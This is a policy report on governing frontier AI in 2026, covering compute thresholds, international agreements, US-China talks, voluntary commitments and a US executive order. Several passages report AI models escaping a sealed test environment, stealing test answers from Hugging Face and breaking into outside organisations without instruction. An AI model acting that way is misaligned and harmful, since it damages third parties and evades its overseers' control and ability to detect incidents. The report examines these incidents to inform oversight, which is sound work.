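# Governing Advanced AI: What Governments and Companies Have and Have Not Agreed On

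## What a governance framework has to do

AI governance is the body of laws, company policies, technical standards and international understandings meant to steer how people develop and use artificial intelligence. Much of it deals with particular applications, such as hiring software or facial recognition. A narrower branch deals with the most capable general-purpose systems, which only a few companies build, including OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (the maker of Claude) and Google DeepMind. These systems could cause severe harm by helping someone attack a power grid or make a biological weapon, or by acting in ways their operators did not intend and cannot easily stop. Most governments and leading companies now accept that these systems need some oversight, but they have not agreed on what form it should take.

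### The basic terms

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. One example is Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic introduced in *Project Glasswing* (2026) as a general-purpose model that could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. Which models count as frontier changes as the technology improves, so the term is awkward as a legal definition. Legislators therefore often use a compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which a rule applies. It is counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), the single arithmetical steps of a calculation. California's statute on frontier AI sets the threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP, or a hundred million billion billion steps. A developer can estimate that figure before training starts, whereas nobody knows for certain what a model can do until someone tests it. The drawback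 is that the amount of computation doesn't measure how dangerous a model is, and a later model may do the same harmful things with far less.

Hard law consists of binding rules that a court or regulator can enforce, such as statutes, regulations and ratified treaties. The European Union's AI Act is hard law, and its enforcers include the European Commission's AI Office and authorities in each member state (Chee, Koh and Lee, 2026, *Global tug of war over AI rules*). Soft law consists of commitments and guidance that no court enforces directly, such as pledges, codes of practice and most technical standards. The White House accord that six AI companies signed in autumn 2026, reported in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter*, is soft law.

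A safety framework is a developer's written account of which severe risks it tests for and what it will do if a model reaches a danger level. A developer might write that it will test whether each new model can guide a novice through making a pathogen, and that it will hold back any model that can until its safeguards work. The company writes the framework and can change it, so on its own it is soft law. Once a statute requires the company to publish the framework, as statutes in several US states now do, a court can enforce at least that duty, even though the company still chose most of the content.

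### Five jobs, and how aviation divides them

A governance framework must assign five jobs, whether it relies on law, voluntary commitments or both. The jobs are to decide which developers and models the rules cover, to obtain information about those models, to check that information, to decide whether a developer may train or release a given model, and to enforce the rules and revise them as the technology changes.

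Aircraft certification shows how law and other mechanisms can share this work. In the United States, the law determines who is covered. A manufacturer that wants to sell an airliner needs a certificate for the design from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), while the builder of a single-seat ultralight does not. The manufacturer supplies most of the information, as calculations and test results, and airlines must report certain malfunctions. Pilots also voluntarily report their own mistakes to a confidential scheme that NASA runs. FAA staff check some of the evidence themselves and leave much of the rest to engineers employed by the manufacturer, who often work to technical standards written by industry committees. Only the FAA can grant the certificate, and it can also ground a fleet and fine offenders. Many improvements to the rules, however, begin with the National Transportation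 Safety Board, a separate body that investigates accidents and can only recommend changes.

This division of labour can fail. After two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, congressional investigators faulted the FAA's oversight of the work it had delegated to Boeing. Someone was responsible for every task, but the checking still failed because some of the checkers depended on the company whose work they were checking.

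For frontier AI, there are candidates for these jobs, but few of the jobs have been firmly assigned. Compute thresholds can define what the rules cover. Safety frameworks provide some information, as does incident reporting, which is a duty or promise to tell an authority about a serious safety failure within a set time. For checking, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small body in the US Commerce Department, tests frontier models by agreement with their developers. *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI* (Kornbluh, 2026) reports that the Trump administration has since renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, its second change of name.

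*Policy on the AI Exponential*, by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposes one way to assign every governance role, modelled on the FAA. Developers whose models exceed a compute threshold would have to submit them to a qualified third party for testing in four areas: cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The tester could be a government agency or a private organisation that the government authorises and inspects. The government could block or reverse a release, but only on those four grounds, and developers would have to report serious incidents promptly. Amodei is not neutral, since his company would be subject to these rules, but few other proposals assign all the responsibilities so explicitly.

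The comparison with aircraft has limits. An airliner's designers know what it is for and can calculate most of its behaviour from established physics, but AI developers discover much of what a model can do after they have trained it. Anthropic said in July 2026 that developers test a model before release "precisely because we don't yet know what it is capable of" (ABC News, *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*, 2026). A model can also do damage while its developer is still testing it, whereas an airliner in its hangar endangers nobody. A framework that requires permission only at release would miss this risk, so the decision about permission also has to cover training and internal use.

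Jonathan Zhang, president of the Singapore AI Association, is more hopeful about the parallel. He told Chee and colleagues that AI could achieve internationally trusted and independently verifiable safety assurance faster than aviation, which took most of the twentieth century, because the goal is already known. He seems right about the institutions, but the comparison between the technologies seems doubtful. Amodei himself expects that the most powerful systems may soon resemble weaponisable nuclear material more than aeroplanes, in which case rules modelled on aviation's would be too weak.

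### Too early, then too late

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge, of the technology policy unit at Aston University in England, described the underlying difficulty, now called the Collingridge dilemma. While a technology is young, people can easily change its course, but they cannot foresee its effects and so do not know what to change. By the time the effects are plain, businesses, investments and habits have grown up around it, and changing it is slow and expensive. The dilemma has no clean solution, because by the time there is evidence to justify a rule, there are usually also people with an interest in resisting it.

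Both halves of the dilemma are visible in AI. On the early side, the European Commission proposed the AI Act in early 2021, some eighteen months before ChatGPT appeared, with uses such as facial recognition in mind (Parekh 2026, *AI*, citing *New York Times* reporting). Amodei says the same difficulty is why he did not seek stricter rules in 2023 and 2024. Anthropic already feared biological weapons and autonomous misbehaviour, he writes, but could not say what form the risks would take or how best to test for them. He argues that a law passed then might have created pointless paperwork while missing the real dangers. The company therefore backed disclosure laws, reasoning that the evidence they produced would let legislators write narrower and better rules later.

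Regulating late is difficult because the financial interests in leaving things as they are have grown very large. Kornbluh points out that Anthropic warned in its stock-market filing that it "may deploy models whose behavior we cannot adequately verify", and still went public at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. Investors who paid that price have reason to resist a rule that could keep the company's next model off the market.

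Requiring disclosure first and adding stricter rules later is a sensible response to the dilemma only if legislators can act quickly once the evidence is in, and their record so far is poor. In Amodei's account, it took four years for AI models to go from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at the major AI companies, and Congress can spend much of that time on one law. Parekh reports that in April 2026, on the day Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte drafted a bipartisan bill to require safety testing of AI models. Five months later the bill had stalled, and the chairman of the responsible House committee expected no vote on AI legislation until 2027. By October Anthropic was offering a newer model, Claude Mythos 5.1, to vetted security professionals.

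Governments hold grave powers, as Amodei concedes, and the hearings and votes that slow lawmaking exist partly to stop them from using those powers in haste. Soft law is faster, since a company can adopt a new safety framework in weeks, but the company can abandon it just as fast. Much of the disagreement between advocates of law and advocates of voluntary commitments is about whether the slowness of law or the ease of abandoning commitments is the greater risk.

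### What made the question urgent in 2026

Until 2026 the debate was largely about harms that had not happened yet. That changed in April, when Anthropic announced that it did not plan to make Mythos Preview generally available. The model had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser, and the company wanted better safeguards before releasing any model that capable to the public. It instead gave access to eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain critical software, so that they could find and repair the flaws first. In June it extended the offer to about 150 more organisations (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026).

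The restriction was probably prudent, but it was one private company's decision. Anthropic judged the danger and chose who would have the model, although it told the technology newsletter Platformer that it had briefed senior US officials before the launch (*Why Anthropic's new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*). Anthropic also warned that such abilities would soon spread, perhaps to developers less committed to safety, and its own restraint does not bind them.

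On 16 July, Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and tools, announced that it had detected an autonomous cyberattack on its systems. Days later, OpenAI disclosed that its own models were responsible. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the episode "a significant security incident", as Fatimah (2026) reports in *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #78* gives the fullest plain account. OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of two models, one of them unreleased, in an environment meant to be sealed off from the internet. The models got out and, without being told to, took the test answers from Hugging Face. They also broke into other companies, and OpenAI did not notice for several days.

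Anthropic then reviewed more than 141,000 of its own test runs and found three cases, the earliest from April, in which its models had broken into outside organisations; two of the three organisations told the company they had not noticed, according to ABC News. Both developers paused some of their testing while they added monitoring (Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*).

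The damage appears to have been small. OpenAI had also removed its models' usual guardrails for the test, so the episode is weak evidence about how they behave with ordinary customers. It is much better evidence about how such incidents are discovered. OpenAI's case came to light because a victim spotted the intrusion, and Anthropic's because the company went looking after OpenAI's became known. For roughly three months, nobody outside Anthropic, and apparently nobody inside it, knew that its earliest incident had happened.

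Resignations brought the argument to a wider public. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic, announced that he was leaving Anthropic and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" in a race to build superintelligence. His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Huamani. A departing employee's opinion alone proves little, but two colleagues who were staying supported parts of it. Evan Hubinger leads Anthropic's alignment research, the work of making AI systems act as their makers intend. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10 percent and said the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence (Fortune, 2026).

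David Robinson's exit from OpenAI in early October is more relevant to the design of rules. Robinson had led the safety reports for twelve of the company's launches. In an essay for *The Atlantic*, he wrote that AI firms were not being "nearly careful enough" and blamed OpenAI's culture rather than a missing rule, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). He also wrote that OpenAI had "thrived by trial and error" and called for the rigour of a nuclear plant, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026). OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices. Robinson's complaint suggests that disclosure alone is not enough, because he produced the kind of document that disclosure laws call for and still thought the care behind it insufficient. Other safety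 leaders had left before him. Gizmodo's timeline of their departures begins in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded two teams with long-term safety missions during that period.

### Where the positions part

People who agree on all of these facts still disagree about what to do, and their disagreements gather around five questions.

- Should the rules bind developers in law, or rest on commitments that companies can adopt and amend faster than any legislature can act?
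- Is it enough for developers to disclose what they tested and what they found, or should they need permission, so that a government can refuse a release?
- Who should check what developers report: the companies themselves, a public body such as CAISI, or private auditors, and who should pay them?
- Which government should decide? In the United States the contest is between the states and Washington, and beyond it between national authorities and some international body.
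- Should governments and companies deliberately slow the development of more capable AI, and could any of them do so without simply handing the lead to a rival?

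## What governments have agreed on internationally

Since 2019, governments have signed many international texts on AI. Nearly all are soft law, meaning non-binding principles and declarations that ministers adopt at a meeting. A treaty creates binding obligations, but signing one only shows that a government intends to join. The obligations apply once that government has ratified the treaty, usually with its parliament's approval, and enough other governments have ratified it too. The only international treaty on AI has not entered into force.

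### Principles and a code of conduct

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich democracies, adopted its AI Principles in May 2019 and revised them in 2024. Under the principles, AI should benefit people and the planet, respect human rights and democratic values, and be robust and safe. People should be able to understand and challenge its results, and the organisations that build or run it should be accountable for how it works. The revision added that people should be able to override, repair or switch off a system that could cause undue harm. Nearly fifty governments adhere to the principles, and in June 2019 the G20, which includes China, endorsed principles drawn from them.

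The OECD's AI principles are a recommendation and are not legally binding. They have mattered mainly because legislators borrow from them. The EU's AI Act and the Council of Europe's convention both define an AI system in nearly the OECD's words, so rules made in different places cover the same kind of system. But the principles apply to every AI system, including spam filters, and contain nothing specific to frontier models.

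In October 2023 the G7 published a code of conduct for organisations that develop the most advanced AI systems, as part of the Hiroshima Process it had begun that year under Japan's presidency. Under the code, developers should test their models before and after release, publish what the models can and cannot do, protect them from theft, and work towards sharing information about incidents. No other intergovernmental text is as close in content to a frontier AI statute, but the G7 governments did not promise to enforce the code. Since 2025 the OECD has published companies' answers to a standard questionnaire about how they follow it, and about twenty organisations answered in the first round. Nobody verifies the answers, and a company that ignores the questionnaire faces no penalty.

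### The only treaty

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature in September 2024. It describes the convention as the first legally binding international treaty meant to keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Parties to the convention must assess the risks of AI systems, give people a way to complain about decisions that affect their rights, and consider whether to ban particular uses.

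The treaty has wide exceptions. It does not cover national defence, and a party need not apply it to activities that protect its national security, although those activities must still respect international law. It also does not cover research on systems not yet available for use, unless testing them could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

The rule on private companies was the main compromise. The treaty's full obligations cover public authorities and companies acting for them. A party must also address the risks from other private activity in a way that fits the treaty's purpose, but it chooses how. According to the declarations in the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, Norway will apply the treaty's principles and obligations to private actors directly, and the EU will do so through its AI Act. Ukraine has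 promised only "other appropriate measures". A government that takes Ukraine's route could rely largely on guidance and voluntary commitments, so even universal ratification would not guarantee binding rules for the companies that build frontier models.

The Council of Europe's AI convention is a long way from taking effect. By late October 2026 it had 21 signatories, most recently Albania, in June (Council of Europe, 2026), but only the EU had ratified it, on 15 May 2026. The convention needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states, and would take effect about three months after that condition is met. The EU is not a member state, so at least three of the four remaining ratifications must come from member states. No EU country has signed in its own right, so those three will probably have to come from countries such as the United Kingdom, Norway or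 Switzerland. A Council of Europe leaflet lists every G7 member as a signatory, which is true only if France, Germany and Italy count through the EU. The United States signed under President Biden, but his successor's hostility to international AI rules makes American ratification very unlikely.

### The summits, from Bletchley to New Delhi

Britain started a separate series of meetings on frontier AI at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the EU signed the Bletchley Declaration. They agreed that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", either accidentally or deliberately. They took on no obligations, but they supported a joint review of the science led by Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian pioneer of deep learning. The review became the International AI Safety Report, which has since appeared in two full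 editions. The United States backed the first but, according to Bengio, declined to back the second.

Governments came closest to a rule for developers at the Seoul summit in May 2024, where leading companies also made safety commitments. Ministers from 27 countries and the EU, but not China, agreed to identify the thresholds at which a frontier model's risks would be severe without mitigation. They planned to have proposals ready for the next summit. If they had succeeded, governments would have had a common definition of the danger level that each company now sets for itself in its safety framework.

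The next summit, in Paris in February 2025, produced no thresholds. France had widened the agenda to include jobs, energy use and access to AI, and about sixty countries and organisations signed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI. China and India signed, but the United States and the United Kingdom refused. The British government complained that the text lacked practical clarity about global governance and did not deal adequately with national security. The American vice-president, JD Vance, warned the summit that excessive regulation could kill a young industry. The two governments therefore had nearly opposite objections, and a revision that satisfied the United Kingdom might well have made the text less acceptable to the United States.

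The February 2026 summit in New Delhi restored the appearance of unity. Nearly ninety countries and international organisations endorsed its declaration, this time including the United States, the United Kingdom and China. The declaration is entirely voluntary and deals mostly with spreading the benefits of AI through shared computing resources, training and scientific cooperation. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the summit that his government totally rejected global governance of AI. Endorsing the declaration was consistent with that position because it did not set up any global governance. The number of signatories had roughly tripled since Bletchley, but the subject had shifted from severe risks to access and development, where governments give up much less by signing.

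### The United Nations: a panel and a dialogue

All of these groups leave out some countries. To include every country, UN members agreed in the Global Digital Compact of 2024 to create a scientific panel and an annual meeting on AI governance. General Assembly resolution 79/325, which members adopted by consensus on 26 August 2025, set the terms for both. Neither can make rules, and both deal only with non-military AI.

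The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve three-year terms in a personal capacity. The UN Secretary-General proposes them and the General Assembly appoints them, with no more than two from any one country. Their task is to summarise the evidence on AI's opportunities and risks each year without recommending particular policies, much as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does for the climate. The Assembly approved the members in February 2026 by 117 votes to two, with the United States and Paraguay voting against. The American delegation argued that the panel exceeded the UN's proper role, objecting more to the institution than to its scientists, two of whom were American.

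The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is an annual UN meeting that lasts at most two days and is mainly meant to facilitate discussion, according to Digital Watch's *Launch of the Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2025). Delegations from 163 countries attended the first session in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, as the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* records. The panel presented a preliminary report there. More than 60 ministers came, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published*.

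What it produced was a summary by its two co-chairs, the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia. Governments do not sign such a summary, which records what the chairs thought they heard. The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* sets out the four areas in which the chairs saw "emerging convergence":

- AI has great promise as well as wide social and economic implications, and countries need the capacity to use it, beyond mere access.
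- Gaps in computing power, data and skills determine which countries can benefit, and closing them will take investment and cooperation.
- Human rights, and the protection of children in particular, matter throughout the life of an AI system.
- No single government, company or institution can govern AI alone.

Hardly any government would object to these points, and none of them imposes a duty on developers. None of the four areas includes a prohibition, although some participants wanted them. In CADE's *Civil society read-out report on inaugural United Nations Global Dialogue*, civil society groups asked the chairs to include prohibitions on biometric mass surveillance and AI that worsens chemical, biological or nuclear threats, among other things.

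Urvashi Aneja and Aarushi Gupta of Digital Futures Lab, an Indian research group, see the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance as a rare opportunity at a time when other avenues for international cooperation are closing (Aneja and Gupta, 2026, *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*). Many of the countries in Geneva have no frontier developer and no seat in the G7, and the Dialogue is one of the few places where they can question the countries that do. But it meets for only two days a year, which is slow for a technology that changes within months. The second session will be in New York in May 2027.

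### American resistance and a Chinese alternative

The Trump administration objects in principle to UN oversight of AI. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that on 22 September 2026 the president told the General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. His officials have argued for some time that international control would give a bureaucracy and rival governments power over a strategic industry. The argument has some merit, because the UN's members include states that use AI to watch and silence their own citizens, and a body that had to satisfy all of them could produce weak or harmful safety rules. It is a much weaker argument against a panel that only summarises research.

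The day after Trump's speech, the heads of the two American companies most involved in the summer's security incidents asked the Security Council for shared rules. Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed starting with something every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. Governments would next build ways to verify each other's commitments, and then a global alert system. Sam Altman of OpenAI called for fast, shared incident reporting. Governments have not agreed to either proposal, or to any of the more ambitious proposals for a treaty to slow development.

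China's stated position is the opposite of the American one. Its foreign ministry said in September 2026 that it wanted the UN to play the main role in AI governance, according to the Free Press Journal's *China Calls For Global AI Governance Framework Amid Rising Concerns* (2026). China also proposed its own body, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, in 2025 and launched it in July 2026 with 29 countries, none of them a major Western democracy. Roytburg describes its appeal to developing countries as a promise to share AI rather than let a few American companies dominate it. Pakistan, a founding member, warned the Security Council that safety measures must not turn into "instruments of denial of technology", a complaint that also applies to American controls on the export of advanced chips.

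That complaint serves China's commercial interests, but it has some merit. Clément Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, told the Council that when OpenAI's models attacked his company, the safeguards on closed American models blocked his staff from using those models for defence, so they used an openly available Chinese model instead. A safety rule can leave victims less protected if it keeps capable models from the people who need them. China's support for the UN, however, is weak evidence that Beijing would accept inspection of its own developers, because the UN bodies it supports have no power to inspect anyone.

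### What Washington and Beijing agreed in 2026

Most frontier developers are American or Chinese, so an understanding between the two governments could matter more than a declaration with ninety signatories. Biden administration officials met their Chinese counterparts in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI, but no regular dialogue followed. In May 2026, Presidents Trump and Xi met in Beijing and agreed to launch an intergovernmental dialogue (Center for International Security and Strategy, Tsinghua University, *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.*, 2026).

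The first exchange took place in New York in September, when US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng. Bessent said the United States had proposed a way for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents relevant to national security. In public, Trump showed little interest in new rules. He wrote on the morning of his summit with Xi that he wanted to leave AI policy "exactly where it is" and that the Justice Department was a sufficient guardrail.

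The summit's written outcome, as given in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), contains three sentences on AI. China and the United States would establish a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI", hold the next exchange in November, and set up a communication channel for AI incidents. Both governments confirmed these steps in statements on 26 September, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). Xinhua's text does not define an incident, name the officials who would use the channel, or require either side to report incidents.

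The presidents met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, where the promised AI talks were to take place alongside a summit of Pacific economies. The two governments published less this time. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that China's official account had a single line on AI, which said the two countries should strengthen communication, prevent AI's security risks and keep the technology "always under human control". Trump told reporters that he and Xi had agreed some "joint guardrails" were needed, but gave no details.

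Bessent made the most specific claim, in a television interview the next day. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him as saying the presidents had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". SI, short for super intelligence, is the administration's term for AI. He added that AI should not be autonomous in major military actions. China's official account has only one line on AI, which does not mention military decisions.

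Thorbecke calls this the lowest imaginable bar for cooperation, which seems a little harsh. In November 2024 Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and Bessent's version would extend the idea to all major military operations. That would be a change for both countries, which declined to join a declaration on responsible military AI at a summit in A Coruña, Spain, earlier in 2026 (Geopolitechs, *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*). The White House put the 2024 agreement in its written account, but the 2026 one rests on what one official said on CNBC. Without a text, neither side can hold the other to a definition of "involved", which might mean anything from approving each strike to approving a campaign in advance.

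Competition continued alongside the talks. In the same week, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, and Bessent said that American laboratories had to keep their lead because that was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) had argued in March that rapid progress on global rules might be possible only in a crisis. The break-ins that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in July were a mild test of that idea. An incident channel followed within about two months, but it came with no rule for developers, and the presidents had agreed to talk about AI before the break-ins became known.

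### What a frontier developer owes under these texts

| Text | Parties | Legal force | Subject | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD AI Principles (2019, revised 2024) | Nearly 50 governments | Not binding | All AI | None |
| G7 Hiroshima code of conduct (2023) | G7 governments; companies join in by choice | Not binding | Developers of advanced AI | None; companies report on themselves |
| Bletchley Declaration (2023) | 28 countries and the EU | Not binding | Frontier risks | None |
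| Seoul ministerial statement (2024) | 27 countries and the EU | Not binding | Thresholds for severe risk | None |
| Council of Europe convention (2024) | 21 signatories, one ratification | Binding once in force | Human rights, democracy, rule of law | National oversight bodies; reports to a conference of parties |
| Paris statement (2025) | About 60, without the US and UK | Not binding | Inclusive and sustainable AI | None |
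| UN resolution 79/325 (2025) | UN members, by consensus | Creates a panel and a dialogue; no duties for developers | Shared science and discussion | None |
| New Delhi Declaration (2026) | Nearly 90, with the US, UK and China | Not binding | Access, growth, trusted AI | None |
| US–China understandings (September 2026) | Two governments | Political commitment | AI dialogue and incident channel | None |
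| US–China understanding on military AI (November 2026) | Two governments, by Bessent's account | No written text | Human involvement in military decisions | None |

If all of these agreements had been in full effect in July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI should have been working towards sharing information about such incidents under the Hiroshima code. But the code sets no deadline and names no authority to notify. The Council of Europe convention might not have applied, because OpenAI was testing and one of the models was unreleased, though a lawyer could argue that a test able to reach other companies' systems put people's rights at risk. Even if the convention had applied, the obligation would have fallen on the US government, which could have chosen how to handle a private company.

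The US–China channel would have let the US government warn China about the break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, but only once it knew about them, and neither company noticed its own models' break-ins promptly. Governments can use such a channel to share only what companies have found and reported to them, so its value depends on whether national or state law requires companies to look for incidents and report them.

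## The case for voluntary commitments

The international texts let each country decide what its developers must do. The US government under President Trump thinks developers should mostly regulate themselves. Meta and the chipmaker Nvidia take a similar view, and in September 2026 both signed the White House accord that set out this approach.

### Why prefer promises to statutes

AI changes every few months, and voluntary commitments can be revised to keep up more quickly than laws can. Seven companies made the first White House commitments in July 2023. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports that these covered models more powerful than any then released, including GPT-4, Claude 2 and DALL-E 2. When eight more companies signed in September, the White House changed the scope to models more powerful than each company's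 own best. Congress usually needs far longer than two months to amend a statute.

Developers also know the most about their models. They hold the training data and the unreleased versions, and they employ the people who built the models, so a regulator has to ask them for nearly everything. A rule written without that knowledge may demand tests that measure the wrong thing. Wang and colleagues are critical of voluntary commitments overall, but they accept that companies working under them can try different methods and aim at something other than minimising legal risk. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, argues more broadly that "bureaucracies and centralized control" would keep AI from improving people's lives, Common Dreams reports. He prefers to regulate AI sector by sector, according to MeriTalk.

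Competition with China is another argument for voluntary commitments. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, argues that competitors copy AI advances within months, so even a two-month lead is very valuable, and a rule that delays American releases by one month could give it away. Companies that share this worry disagree about the export controls that deny China advanced chips. Zuckerberg wants to keep them, whereas Nvidia, which would like to sell chips there, has argued against them. Zuckerberg also concedes that American developers may sometimes be more than a few months ahead, and that taking longer over a release could then be safer. So although his argument is a good one against a fixed waiting period for every model, it is a weak case for ruling out mandatory delays altogether.

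Trump's argument is about reputation. "If something goes wrong, their companies are at stake," he said in September, as Scribner, Mills and Curi report in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (2026). A developer whose model caused a disaster could lose customers, staff and much of its market value before any regulator acted. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that month, 73 percent of Americans worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

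Concern for reputation restrains a company most when people can see a harm and trace it to that company. It had little effect on Anthropic's break-ins while nobody knew of them. It is also limited because a company can lose no more than it is worth, and the worst accidents that developers themselves describe would do far more damage than that to other people.

### Meta's alternative to pre-release review

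The fullest statement of the position by a developer is Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, an essay Zuckerberg published on 10 August 2026. He told Axios, in *Zuckerberg* (2026), that centralisation worried him more than any specific risk other people talk about. He argues that safety comes from a balance of power. A litigant who was alone in having a superintelligent lawyer could unfairly gain the upper hand with a weak case, but courts would become fairer than they are today if everybody had such a lawyer. Similarly, the sole owner of a superintelligent hacking system could break into almost anything, but if everyone had one, defenders would use it to strengthen every system. On this view, the most dangerous course is for a leading laboratory to train a powerful model and keep it for itself.

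Zuckerberg nevertheless wants the government involved early. In a pre-release review, a developer must wait while officials examine the finished model. He proposes that developers instead share checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training, and lend technical staff to the government. Officials could use the checkpoints to find and fix weaknesses in critical systems while training continued, so the model's public release would hardly be delayed.

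This has an advantage over a review at release, which would come too late for a break-in during testing, like OpenAI's. But a checkpoint is only a rough guide to the finished model, which may gain important abilities late in training or from tools its developer later connects to it. Under Zuckerberg's proposal, officials would also have early knowledge and borrowed engineers but no power to make a company wait.

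His argument from balance also seems much stronger for software than for biology. Defenders can often fix a software flaw within days and send the fix to every user, but nobody can make and distribute a vaccine against a new pathogen that fast. Zuckerberg says this risk calls for humility because there are few precedents. He would control the physical production of dangerous materials and speed up the approval of cures. He would also adjust the strategy if harmful cases began to appear, but in a pandemic that could be far too late.

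Mark Zuckerberg does not think that he or anyone else should decide alone how to deploy superintelligence. Meta's independent directors will approve the safety criteria for releases and review whether each release meets them, and he encourages other developers to do something similar. This is a useful check on a hurried product team, but a weaker one on Zuckerberg, who controls a majority of Meta's votes and can therefore replace the directors. Meta also plans to resume releasing open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. If one of these releases turns out to be a mistake, Meta cannot recall the downloaded copies, whereas it could withdraw a model that runs on its own servers.

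### The executive order of June 2026

The Trump administration does have a form of pre-release review, but companies choose whether to take part. Trump created it on 2 June 2026 with Executive Order 14409, published as the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The order gave agencies 60 days to set up a process that runs as follows:

1. Agencies develop classified benchmarks, in effect secret tests of a model's advanced cyber capabilities, and set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model".
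2. A developer may ask the government whether a model it is still building meets that definition. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency, decides after consulting other officials.
3. The developer may then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days, under agreed protections for confidentiality, security and intellectual property.
4. The developer and the government together choose "trusted partners", which get the model early so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

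The order counts the 30 days back from the release to trusted partners, not from the public release, as news reports usually describe it. The law firm Skadden, in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026), reads the order to mean that a narrow release to those partners would come before a broad one, so the public could wait longer than a month. The benchmarks cover only cyber capabilities, so a model that could guide someone through making a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking would not qualify.

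The order then states that nothing in this part authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. That clause restricts what officials may do under the order but does not affect their other legal powers. In the same month, the administration used export controls to take two Anthropic models off the market temporarily.

Trump had been due to sign a broader version on 21 May but postponed it, saying he did not like "certain aspects" of it. He reportedly did so after calls from David Sacks, his former AI adviser, and other technology leaders (Mitchell, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*, 2026). An anonymous blog post, *Artificial intelligence policy* (2026), says Sacks warned the president that voluntary review could become more than voluntary. The post is weak evidence of what Sacks said, but the worry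 is reasonable. The law firm Ropes & Gray told clients in *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) that a voluntary framework tends to become the standard of care expected of everyone when many companies join, and that a company that stays out may come under informal pressure. Supporters of regulation might see this tendency, which opponents consider a danger, as the best reason to start with a voluntary scheme.

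### How Washington has carried out the order

Some companies were already cooperating with the government. In May CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, signed agreements that allowed it to evaluate models before and after release, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Forlini's *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026) reports that OpenAI worked closely with the government before launching GPT-5.6 on 9 July, and that later in July Google said it had given officials early access to a cybersecurity model. No statute required either company to do so, although after Anthropic's experience in June both had reason to think that refusing could harm them.

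The White House said on 3 August that it had finished its AI framework on time but would not say what was in it (Axios, *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*). The next day, officials went through it with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and other companies. Only companies that take part will see the details, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026).

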